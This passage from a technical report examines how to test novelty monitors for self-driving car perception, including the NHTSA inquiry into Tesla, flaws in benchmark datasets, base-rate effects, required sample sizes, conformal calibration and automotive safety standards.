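The monitor's design isn't public, but NHTSA's questions give some clues. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asks how the system identifies an obscured view, mentioning confidence scores and sensor checks as possible answers, and asks for the "threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert". For two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requests the training data size, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and counts of correct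 and incorrect results.

These questions suggest that at least part of the monitor is a classifier trained to detect visibility problems. If so, the classifier may have learned to recognise fog, and missing ordinary fog would then be a classification error rather than overconfidence about an unfamiliar input. It could also be a threshold problem, if the fog raised the monitor's score to just below the cut-off.

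Another possibility is that Tesla accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking related to poor visibility, and whether the change made the system miss more real cases. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A monitor that detects glare correctly could still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

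Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms. The agency must do an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. As of early December, the investigation appears to still be open, with no recall for this defect.

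### Which failures match the classifier's

Unknown objects that an object detector confidently labels are the clearest match. Better scores such as SAFE's help considerably, but they still miss an aeroplane that looks enough like a truck.

A missing box needs a different remedy, such as an extra class or a sensor that detects solid objects without classifying them, but its cause might be related. If the network labels the region around a sofa "background" as confidently as it labels bare asphalt, it has made the same mistake as the classifier, with background as an additional class. Researchers could check this by recording the background score at the position of every missed obstacle. If these scores were only slightly above those for known objects, a lower cut-off would recover many of the obstacles but also produce more false boxes.

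The simulated failures of damaged networks are ordinary errors on familiar images, and DAVE-2 has no class confidence that could be too high. The public record on Tesla's monitor supports only the finding that a self-check on production cars missed common conditions or reported them too late. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's request for thresholds and error counts could settle whether the self-check used a confidence score, if they become public.

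## What a test set must contain

A carmaker needs a test set containing unfamiliar objects to measure how often a monitor misses them. Published test sets have flaws that make monitors look better or worse than they are, and each flaw suggests a requirement for a road test.

### Correct labels

A test of novelty detection compares normal pictures with novel ones, so labelling errors in either group distort the result. Besides ImageNet-O and the test set of Galil and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked ten sets that researchers use as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers. Known ImageNet objects appeared in 2.5% of the pictures in the cleanest set (plants) and in 59.5% of those in Places (scenes).

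Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class, and "hay" is a known class. Others occur because a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife. The "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset often show zebras, another known class. Some of the confident predictions that Li, Lu and colleagues counted as failures on those pictures may therefore have been correct.

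Removing the mislabelled pictures from Species, a set of wildlife photographs, cut a vision transformer's miss rate by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The labelling errors had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

The photographs on which Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE have the same problem. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) searched the OpenImages part with an object detector that recognises over 500 classes. It found known objects in 104 of 1,852 photographs, and these objects made up about 13% of the tested networks' detections. Including them raised the measured miss rate by 9.85 points when the known classes came from PASCAL VOC and by 5.58 points when they came from BDD100K.

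Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, checked the same benchmark by hand and found people in 106 photographs and dining tables in 142. With the people removed, softmax confidence still missed 77% to 78% of the mistaken boxes on BDD100K, almost as many as Wilson and colleagues had found. So bad labels don't explain softmax's poor result.

The normal images must also be checked for novel objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images contain at least one. If a novelty detector correctly flags such an object, the test counts it as a false alarm. Suppose 3 of 100 "normal" boxes show novel objects and the detector flags all three. To accept 95 boxes, it can flag only two more, so its threshold has to be looser than it should be and it misses more novel objects.

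Automatic cleaning can introduce a different error. Wu and colleagues built new test sets by discarding every photograph in which another network detected a known class with at least 25% confidence. If that network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a car, the photograph is discarded, even though a hard test needs such photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult set without checking the photographs by hand.

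A road test also needs a written rule for what counts as novel. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a 2025 paper on lidar anomalies, warns that supposed anomalies such as traffic cones and barriers may appear in the training data. The list of labelled classes isn't enough to rule this out, since a network may have trained on street scenes containing unlabelled dogs. It would help to record whether each test object's class is on the list and whether similar objects appear in the training images.

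### Realistic objects

An object pasted into a street scene has a cut edge and the lighting, sharpness and camera noise of another photograph. A novelty detector may react to these differences instead of the object. One simple control is to paste ordinary cars into the scenes in the same way. If the detector flags the pasted cars but accepts the original ones, it is responding to the pasting.

A test set that contains only simulated objects can also make the wrong method look best. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, inserted objects from several sources into real lidar scans. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 96% on objects from a driving simulator, the highest of any method tested. On real bike racks, signs and potted plants that the network had mistaken for pedestrians, its AUROC was 83%, and other methods did better.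 Realism is not the only reason for the gap, because softmax also reached 96% on one group of real objects.

Some test sets avoid pasting objects into images but have other limitations. BDD-Anomaly leaves trains and motorcycles out of training and treats them as novel, so its images are real but the objects are very ordinary. RoadAnomaly uses web photographs of real, unusual objects, but Ilyas and colleagues note that the viewpoint and scale differ from those of a camera mounted on a car. Filming real objects on real roads with the car's own cameras is probably the most reliable approach, but it is also the most expensive.

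### Objects that developers have not used

If developers train or tune a novelty detector on objects like those in the test set, its score partly measures how well it recognises those objects. This happened with Lee and Kang's linear rule.

This overlap is easy to miss in road benchmarks. Many methods train on objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, and Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static the same way. Even if no object appears in both the training and test sets, the streets and the pasting methods are similar.

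A test set for road scenes should share no object classes, locations or methods of producing images with the training set. Removing any shared objects from the training set and retraining, as Ilyas and colleagues did, is a useful check. This separation is hardly possible for large networks pretrained on internet images, because nobody can be confident that those images include no sofas on roads. Test designers can still keep their own photographs off the internet.

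### Distance, lighting, place and motion

A car has to detect an obstacle while it can still stop. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², stopping takes about 33 metres from 50 km/h and about 105 metres from 100 km/h. A sofa covers roughly a tenth as many pixels at 105 metres as at 33, so a score that pools pixels mostly reflects nearby objects. *OoDIS* (2024) is a benchmark that counts whole objects on roads and weights large and small ones equally. It reports that current methods struggle particularly with small and distant objects.

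Lighting and country affect false alarms as well as misses. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) applied methods trained on German streets to LidarSOD, a dataset from India. All the methods wrongly flagged many ordinary areas, and they flagged more at night. The paper gives example images but no false-alarm rate. The examples are consistent with what Henriksson and colleagues found on American and Israeli roads.

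A test set also needs plenty of ordinary driving to measure false alarms. *AD4AD* (2026) points out that RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contain only images with anomalies. RoadObstacle21 also scores only the road, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that this hides false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. The road should also contain ordinary objects, because if every object on it is an anomaly, a monitor could score well by flagging anything that isn't asphalt.

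A test set must include video because a car approaches an object over many frames. Most benchmarks consist of single images, so they can't show whether a monitor that flags a sofa on the road in one frame out of ten is good enough or useless. That depends on when the flagged frame comes and how the car combines scores across frames.

For other kinds of variation, the list of corner cases by Breitenstein and colleagues could serve as a checklist. It includes people with walking frames or crutches, a demonstration that fills the street, headlights that blind the camera, and the switch to driving on the left after a trip through the Channel Tunnel.

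### What newer collections add

Three newer collections fill some of these gaps. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains unusual objects found in existing recordings. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) contains simulated ones, and *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) contains real ones filmed in several kinds of weather.

| Collection | Novel or unusual objects | Conditions |
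|---|---|---|
| CODA | 5,937 objects of 34 classes in 1,500 real scenes | Germany, Singapore and China; 9% night, 4% rain |
| AnoVox | 178 kinds of simulated object in five sizes | Eight simulated towns; sun, cloud and rain |
| DriveOSS | Real objects in 33 sequences, such as ladders, chairs and shopping carts | Clear, cloudy, night, rain and snow |

CODA has the most natural scenes, since most of its objects were on the road by chance. The best object detector tested on it had an average recall of only 12.8%. But the selection probably left out many of the objects that matter most here. For the largest part of CODA, Li and colleagues used lidar to find solid objects in a million scenes. They then dropped candidates that a segmentation network had labelled as background, including "road", and those that overlapped a box from an existing object detector. These filters would have removed an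 obstacle that the segmentation network labelled "road" or the detector labelled "car". Annotators added some missed objects later, but only in scenes already selected.

AnoVox's developers also generated its training data, so they had full control over what counts as normal. Each scenario is a 20-second drive that starts without an anomaly, which lets AnoVox test both false alarms and reaction time. The anomalous objects range from cardboard boxes to Pokémon and hot-air balloons. The training data covers only noon and sunset, with no night or snow. Because the scenes are simulated, results may not carry over to a real camera.

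DriveOSS comes closest to meeting the requirements. Yan and colleagues recorded its training and test scenes in different places, and they set each method's threshold on one group of sequences before testing the method on another. Known classes were also harder in the new places, where the best network's mean IoU on them fell from 58% to 41%.

The DriveOSS test set has only 16 sequences, with two each for night, cloud, rain and snow. The clear-weather sequences contain 77% of the anomalous lidar points, and the night sequences contain under 4%. A monitor could miss every anomalous point at night and still find 96% overall, so each condition needs its own score. The published scores are calculated on lidar points, even for networks that also use cameras, and each frame is scored separately.

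### A severity-graded road test

None of these collections shows which novel classes a particular car's network is most confident about. Galil and colleagues developed a method for finding such classes for ImageNet classifiers, and it could be adapted to a car's network. In the table below, "published" marks their method and "new" marks proposed extensions that still need testing.

| Step | Published | New |
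|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect novel classes | Use classes that the network may encounter | Grade the hazard of each class |
| 2. Split each class in two | Use different pictures for ranking and testing | Use different physical objects and places |
| 3. Run the network on the ranking part | Average its confidence for each class | Record objects without a box separately |
| 4. Form severity levels | Sort the classes by average confidence | Use fewer levels |
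| 5. Run the network on the test part | Report results by level | Use the car's own threshold and report misses by hazard |

People first grade how hazardous each object is, before anyone runs the network. A simple scale separates objects the car must avoid, such as a concrete block, from objects it can safely drive over, such as a plastic bag.

Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one frame of a sofa is in the ranking part and the next is in the test part, the test only repeats the ranking. Galil and colleagues could split their pictures at random, but the two parts of a road test set must contain different sofas on different streets.

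In the third step, a ranking by confidence alone would treat objects without a box as the easiest, because they have low confidence in every known class. In the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues audited, a network trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages photographs. They also found that objects unlike the known classes were more likely to go undetected, while similar objects were more likely to get a known label. A missing box should therefore count as a separate kind of failure, at any severity level.

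Driving research has a partial precedent for this. Huang and colleagues kept only inserted objects that the tested network had detected with a confidence above 0.3, which made their test specific to that network. The test had one level of difficulty and left out objects the network did not detect.

For a hypothetical example, take 60 novel classes with 10 test objects each, divided into three levels of 20 classes. The car's network draws a box around every object, and the monitor misses the following numbers:

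| Severity level | Must avoid: missed / tested | Safe to drive over: missed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 / 120 | 1 / 80 |
| Middle | 6 / 100 | 8 / 100 |
| High | 32 / 80 | 30 / 120 |
| All | 39 / 300 | 39 / 300 |

The overall miss rate is 13% for both kinds of object, but the rate for dangerous objects at the high level is 40%. The rise from low to high is by design, as with the ImageNet levels, so the useful results are the 40% rate and the list of classes that account for it.

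Engineers could then check which of those 32 objects the network labelled "road". Those objects would need another safeguard, such as lidar. If the monitor uses one fixed threshold, ranking classes by the share of objects that pass it might also be better than ranking them by average confidence, since half the objects in a class can pass even when the class's average confidence is modest. Ten objects per class would give only a rough ranking, and the number needed depends on how precise it has to be.

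### When the network changes

A new version of the network can be confident about different objects than the old one. Suppose the old version labelled horse-drawn carriages "car", and the developers fixed this by adding carriages to the training data. The new version would score much better on the old version's hardest classes. But it may now be just as confident that hay bales are cars, and developers wouldn't expect this because the old ranking lists hay bales as low difficulty.

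The ranking has to be redone after any change to the network, the camera, the image processing or the confidence score. This takes fairly little work, because the same pictures can be ranked again without new filming.

New rankings make it hard to track progress, though. If the miss rate at the high level falls from 40% to 30%, the two figures refer to different classes, and the new version may be no better at detecting the objects that the old one missed. So the carmaker also needs a set that stays the same for every version. People should choose its objects without help from any network, to avoid the selection problem in CODA.

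The fixed set should also be hidden from the developers. If they see which objects the monitor missed, they will add similar ones to the training data, and the set will no longer test whether the monitor detects unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan hide their test labels, and the STU dataset has a private test set to which anyone can submit results. For cars, an independent body could hold the pictures and report only totals. A company could still use the totals to pick the best of 50 versions, so the number of attempts would need a limit.

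### No list of unknowns is complete

One objection to any test set is that it contains only objects somebody thought of or found, while the danger comes from unforeseen ones. Breitenstein and colleagues write that there are infinitely many corner cases, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts a network might encounter.

A monitor that misses 2% of objects from 60 hand-picked test classes won't necessarily miss 2% of unfamiliar objects on the road, because the test classes may be easier or harder to detect than the ones the car encounters.

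A finite test set can still reveal failures. A monitor that accepts eight of ten horse-drawn carriages is unreliable on carriages, no matter how many other classes the test omits. The set can also be used to compare two monitors on the same objects. Holding out a whole category, such as all animals, during development gives some idea of how the monitor handles a kind of object that nobody planned for.

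To estimate the monitor's miss rate on real roads, the carmaker needs a sample of real encounters with obstacles. It could record a fixed number of kilometres within the operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which it designed the car) and have people or lidar find every obstacle, without using the monitor under test. The miss rate on those obstacles would apply to similar driving. Most of the obstacles would probably be bags, cones and bits of tyre, so the sample would provide little information about rare classes and could not replace the severity-graded test.

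The same recordings can show roughly how incomplete the list of classes is. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, does this by counting the classes that appear exactly once. If 30 of 2,000 recorded obstacles are the only examples of their class, the chance that the next obstacle belongs to an unrecorded class is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%. This holds only while the roads, seasons and traffic stay similar, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the next new object will be.

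## Measures, thresholds and sample sizes

Even with a good test set, a carmaker can choose a measure that is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in driving. AUROC, the usual summary figure, doesn't depend on how rare novel objects are, and they are very rare on the road.

### Base rates

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the frames that show a novel object and flags 5% of the normal ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%, which would look excellent in a paper. But with a camera that records 10 frames a second, the monitor flags about 1,800 normal frames an hour, or one every two seconds.

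Precision depends on how common frames with a novel object are. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

where p is the share of frames with a novel object, TPR the share of those that the monitor catches and FPR the false-alarm rate. In a test set that is half novel, precision is 95%. If one frame in 100,000 shows a novel object, which is only a guess at the real figure, precision is 0.00019. About one flagged frame in 5,000 is then real.

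Computer security has the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and reports that most machine-learning methods still raise false alarms on about one normal input in 100, and rare exceptions on one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, a driving monitor would flag 36 normal frames an hour, and fewer than one in 100 flagged frames would actually be out-of-distribution.

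For half of the flagged frames to be truly out-of-distribution, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Assuming normally distributed scores, that change would make a useless monitor usable but raise AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.99999, a difference that rounding could hide.

AUROC also doesn't show how sensitive a monitor is to its exact threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) plots misses and false alarms against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves. One of the nine models it compares has an AUROC above 95% but ranks last on this measure.

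### Encounters instead of frames

The 1,800 flagged frames could be one alarm lasting three minutes or 1,800 separate alarms, which a passenger would experience differently. A better measure is the number of distinct alarms per hour or per kilometre, with a written rule for when two alarms close together count as one. For missed detections, the natural unit is the encounter, meaning one approach to one object.

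Detection rates counted per frame can differ greatly from those counted per encounter. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested several monitors on simulated runs of Baidu's Apollo driving software. These monitors predict a collision within the next three seconds rather than detect novelty, but their results can be counted in the same two ways. In a motorway scenario, 25 of 75 test runs ended in a collision. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, the paper's own monitor caught only 49% of the dangerous frames but raised an alarm in all 25 collision runs.

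With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, the monitor also raised a false alarm in 42 of the 50 runs without a collision, judging by the reported precision, even though the runs lasted only about 22 seconds on average. Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduced this only to 39. A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of safe frames, reduced it to 19, but the monitor then missed 9 of the 25 collisions.

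An encounter count also needs a time window. A rule-based monitor in the same comparison got credit for 3 of the 25 collisions only because its alarms happened to fall in runs that later ended in a collision. Every frame it flagged in those runs was safe.

A score may also drift over a recording for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, checks for this by labelling the later part of undisturbed runs as anomalous. An AUROC well above 0.5 on such runs means the score changes with time. Road tests in which the obstacle always appears near the end of the clip could reward a monitor for the same drift.

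### Early enough to brake

An alarm that comes too late to act on should count as a miss. Suppose a car is approaching a sofa on the road at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay. It travels 22 metres during the delay and 49 while braking, so it needs about 72 metres to stop. If the monitor requires three consecutive flagged frames at 10 frames a second, this adds 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres. The first flagged frame must therefore come when the car is at least 76 metres from the sofa.

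A sofa on the road is visible from 150 metres, or for about 67 frames. Monitor A flags every frame once the car is within 50 metres, roughly 22 frames. Its alarm leaves 23 metres for braking, and the car hits the sofa at about 58 km/h. Monitor B flags three consecutive frames at 100 metres and none after that. The car stops in time if it keeps braking once the alarm has sounded. A per-frame count would still score A about seven times higher than B.

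The deadline depends on speed, road surface and what the car does after an alarm, so a test report should state all three. In an intersection scenario, Cheng and colleagues found that a simple time-to-collision rule caught every collision, but typically only 1.1 seconds ahead, barely more than the delay assumed here. Their own monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds. They caution that very early warnings tend to bring more false alarms. *MarMot* (2023) shows this trade-off by testing monitors on a small physical vehicle and in a simulator with progressively shorter reaction windows.

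### Fixing the threshold before the test

A car's detector runs with a single threshold, which the manufacturer has to choose before seeing the test results. Common benchmark measures are not calculated this way. The version of FPR95 used in road benchmarks, for example, sets the threshold using the anomalies in the test set, which a manufacturer can't do for objects that haven't appeared yet.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance when choosing a threshold, using 24 monitors and nine threats like those in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues. Thresholds chosen with examples of the threat in the test did best, and the paper concludes that one can't expect comparable results without them. Thresholds chosen with examples of the other eight threats did no better than those chosen with normal images alone. The selection criterion also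 mattered, since choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score produced a monitor that rejected everything in 116 of 864 trials.

A threshold fixed in advance may still miss its target false-alarm rate. Cheng and colleagues correctly set their thresholds on separate validation runs, but their precision and recall figures imply that the motorway monitor flagged about 7% of safe test frames with the threshold meant for 5%, and about 1.9% with the one meant for 1%. This may be because the more than 10,000 validation frames came from only 25 runs.

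### How many encounters are enough

If a monitor misses a share m of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent ones without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. A carmaker whose monitor misses none of 299 encounters can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives about 300 encounters for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Every miss makes the requirement larger:

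| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The same approximation works for false alarms. If a monitor raises none in 300 hours of ordinary driving, its false-alarm rate is below one per 100 hours with 95% confidence, provided that false alarms occur independently.

The carmaker has to fix the number of encounters and permitted misses before testing starts. Otherwise it could restart the test after each miss until it passed by luck. The test can also fail monitors that meet the limit. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes the zero-miss version only 22% of the time.

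If a novel object stays in view for five seconds and one frame in 100,000 shows one, a car on public roads encounters one about every 139 hours. Collecting 299 encounters would take about 41,500 hours of driving, and 2,995 would take about 416,000. Staged encounters on a test track are far quicker to collect, but the carmaker chooses the objects.

Frames can't make up the numbers, because neighbouring frames from one encounter are nearly identical and so not independent. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make the same point about robots in general, whose inputs within one run are highly correlated. A standard correction for groups of m related observations with correlation ρ is

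effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Ten sofas filmed for 30 frames each give 300 frames. If results for frames of the same sofa have a correlation of 0.9, those 300 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent observations. Separate encounters can also be correlated. Driving up to the same sofa 299 times in one afternoon mostly shows how the monitor handles that sofa in that light.

The bound also holds only for the mix of objects in the sample. Suppose a monitor misses every horse-drawn carriage and nothing else, and carriages make up one encounter in 1,000. Its overall miss rate is 0.1%, and it passes the 299-encounter test about three times in four. The resulting bound would be correct for the average encounter, but it would not show that the monitor misses every carriage.

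Misses on high-confidence outliers should therefore be reported separately and measured on their own sample. If 30 of the 299 encounters involve such objects and the monitor misses none, the data support only a miss rate below about 9.5% for them. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take 299 encounters with high-confidence outliers alone, again with no misses. In the hypothetical severity test with 32 misses among the 80 hardest dangerous objects, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 51% even if all 80 are independent, which is wide but enough to show that the monitor fails on them.

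### Conformal testing

Conformal testing turns any novelty score into a test with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure, which for a camera would go like this:

1. Train the network and the score on normal images.
2. Compute the score for n other normal images, the calibration set. A low score means unfamiliar.
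3. For a new image x, count the calibration images that score as low as x or lower.
4. Compute the p-value, u(x) = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag the image if u(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate one is willing to accept.

With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, the monitor flags an image that scores lower than all but four of them, because its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. It accepts an image if 49 calibration images score at or below it, because the p-value is then 5%.

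The guarantee holds because a normal new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking among the lowest ten is therefore 1%, however poorly the score detects out-of-distribution images.

This 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a carmaker has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, show how much the true rate varies between sets by splitting a large collection of house-number pictures into 53 calibration sets. The variation follows a known formula, which for 999 images and α = 1% puts the true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues derive a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of individual sets, such as 90%,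 but detects fewer out-of-distribution inputs. Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to AUROC and FPR95 and recommend it for certification, where estimates should be conservative.

Detecting rare objects requires a large calibration set. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 images. These must be independent, and successive video frames are not. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits this rate on average when all p-values share one calibration set. But even with a limit of 50%, the procedure can flag a single novel frame among an hour's 36,000 only if its p-value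 is at most one in 72,000.

The guarantee no longer holds when normal driving conditions change, because the null hypothesis is that the new input follows the same distribution as the calibration data (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026). For example, a monitor calibrated in a dry summer may raise many more false alarms in November. Unnoticed novel objects in the calibration set instead make the test flag too few inputs, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025).

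None of this limits how many out-of-distribution images the detector misses. If an image of a carriage scores higher than 900 of the 999 calibration images, its p-value is 0.901, and the detector wouldn't flag it at any sensible α. The calibration set contains no carriages, and the symmetry argument doesn't apply to an image from a different source.

A bound on misses requires examples of what the monitor is supposed to catch. Sinha and colleagues collected such examples for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Its network had trained on clear mornings, and when rain set in, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs they plot. They calibrated the alarm on runs in the new conditions and obtained a guarantee for each whole run rather than each frame. Calibration took far fewer examples than training the network. The guarantee covers only conditions like those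 in the calibration runs, so the method suits a known problem such as rain better than an unforeseen object.

### When novelty detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method that trains only on normal data could come with a general guarantee. They measure a rule by the risk

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in is its average loss on normal inputs, R_out its average loss on OOD inputs and α the weight of the second. Detection is learnable for a family of problems if some method gets ever closer to the lowest risk its rules allow as the training data grows, whichever problem in the family it faces. The answer depends on the family:

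| What is known about normal and OOD inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| They overlap | No, if the available rules could handle either kind perfectly on its own |
| They never overlap | For standard networks and scores, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| The normal data come from one of finitely many distributions | Only if a single rule is close to the best on the normal data and on every kind of OOD input at once |
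| A minimum distance separates them | Yes, with a suitable set of rules |

In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap. For example, a grey shape in fog could be a distant car or a cow. Whether the monitor should flag it depends on how often cars and cows each look like that, which can't be estimated from pictures of cars alone.

The third row is more surprising, since a perfect rule exists when normal and novel inputs never overlap. However, finite training data leave gaps, and a gap could hold either kind of input. The result covers softmax confidence, the temperature-scaled version in ODIN and the energy score. Fang and colleagues present the finite case as theoretical support for these scores. This probably gives a carmaker little practical assurance, because the number of possible digital images is finite but enormous: a one-megapixel colour image can take 256 to the power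 of three million forms.

Using a measure without a threshold, such as AUROC, doesn't avoid the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They use a weaker definition, in which the amount of data needed may differ from problem to problem with no common upper limit. Lack of overlap between normal and OOD inputs is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a minimum distance, or if they don't overlap and the probability density of either changes smoothly. If the normal data also fit inside a region of limited size, as pixel values do, a common upper limit exists. They suggest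 that real data may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work in practice.

A minimum distance between street scenes and handwritten digits is plausible, but it is much less plausible between a car and a horse-drawn carriage at 80 metres, especially in the features of a network that never had to tell them apart. The theorems imply that a carmaker can't derive a low miss rate from normal driving data alone and has to make assumptions about the novel objects or test with some. They concern guarantees for whole families of problems, so they don't imply that a given monitor will miss a given carriage.

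### Tests in which the car reacts

Most of the figures so far come from recordings, where an alarm has no effect on how the car drives. In a closed-loop test, the car responds to the alarm, which changes what the camera records next. Braking early may prevent a collision, but it may also leave the car stuck behind a harmless object such as a bag.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a safeguard of this kind in the simulator benchmark Fail2Drive, which pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. On average, seven driving models had done 16.3% worse on the unusual versions. The safeguard uses cameras, lidar and a vision-language model to build its own description of the scene, and checks each path the driving network proposes. If no path passes, it tries manoeuvres such as braking, going round the obstacle or reversing.

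The safeguard raised the share of completed routes on both versions with all three driving networks tested, and driving scores improved more on the unusual routes. Most of the newly completed routes had previously ended in a collision, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. In some runs the car avoided the collision but then stood still because no manoeuvre passed the check. On a second benchmark the ride also became less comfortable.

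These results concern a whole safety layer, so they can't be credited to novelty detection. For Fail2Drive, the developers also added modules trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles, and part of the gain may come from better detection of known dangers. But the measures are the right ones for a road monitor. A car that never moves could score well if only collisions were counted, but the benchmark's success rate and driving score also depend on reaching the end of the route.

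Sinha and colleagues add the requirement that a safe response to an alarm must always be available. Many earlier studies took this for granted, and they give the example of a delivery drone that reacts to an alarm by landing, possibly on a road. In their runway simulations, the controller plans ahead so that it can always reach a safe fallback using only measurements that still work when the camera network fails. A car would similarly have to slow down in advance wherever it has no safe place to stop, which would lengthen every trip, including those without an alarm.

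## What road approval would require of a novelty detector

Authorities approve vehicles and driving systems, not novelty detectors. They consider a novelty detector as evidence in a safety case, in which the manufacturer supports a claim about safety with an argument and data.

The claim might be that a robotaxi avoids solid objects in its lane on city streets. The argument might be that the camera network recognises most of them, a monitor flags the rest, and the car then stops in time. The data would include the monitor's miss rate, but also how far the car is from an object when the monitor flags it and the car's braking distance on wet roads.

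### What the technical standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics, covers hazards from components that malfunction. A camera network that labels a deer "car" hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, because its hardware and software are working as designed. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes this gap and cites an analysis in which about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning. For example, engineers must trace each requirement to a part of the design, but nobody can point to the part of a trained network that implements "recognise pedestrians".

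ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware but has no equivalent for unfamiliar objects. At the standard's strictest safety level, the design should stop 99% of hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, from causing a hazard on their own.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises its process. Engineers test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous, then search for others they had not thought of and add any they find to the list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and change the system if the remaining risk is too high. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so images made to fool a network need a separate security analysis.

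ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine-learned components, including their training data, the safety argument for them and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists topics that a safety case must address, among them machine learning and unknown hazards. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold on the road.

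None of these four standards sets a rate at which a monitor must detect unfamiliar objects. ISO/TS 5083, a newer document for Level 3 and 4 systems, includes numerical limits on risk, but the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* presents them as "example solutions".

According to Mohseni and colleagues, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both suggest runtime monitors. Traditional monitors check fixed rules to detect, for example, that a program has crashed or that the car has left its operational design domain. Predicting that a network is about to mislabel an object is a different task, and Mohseni and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues' proof as a reason not to rely on softmax outputs for it.

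### The law in late 2026

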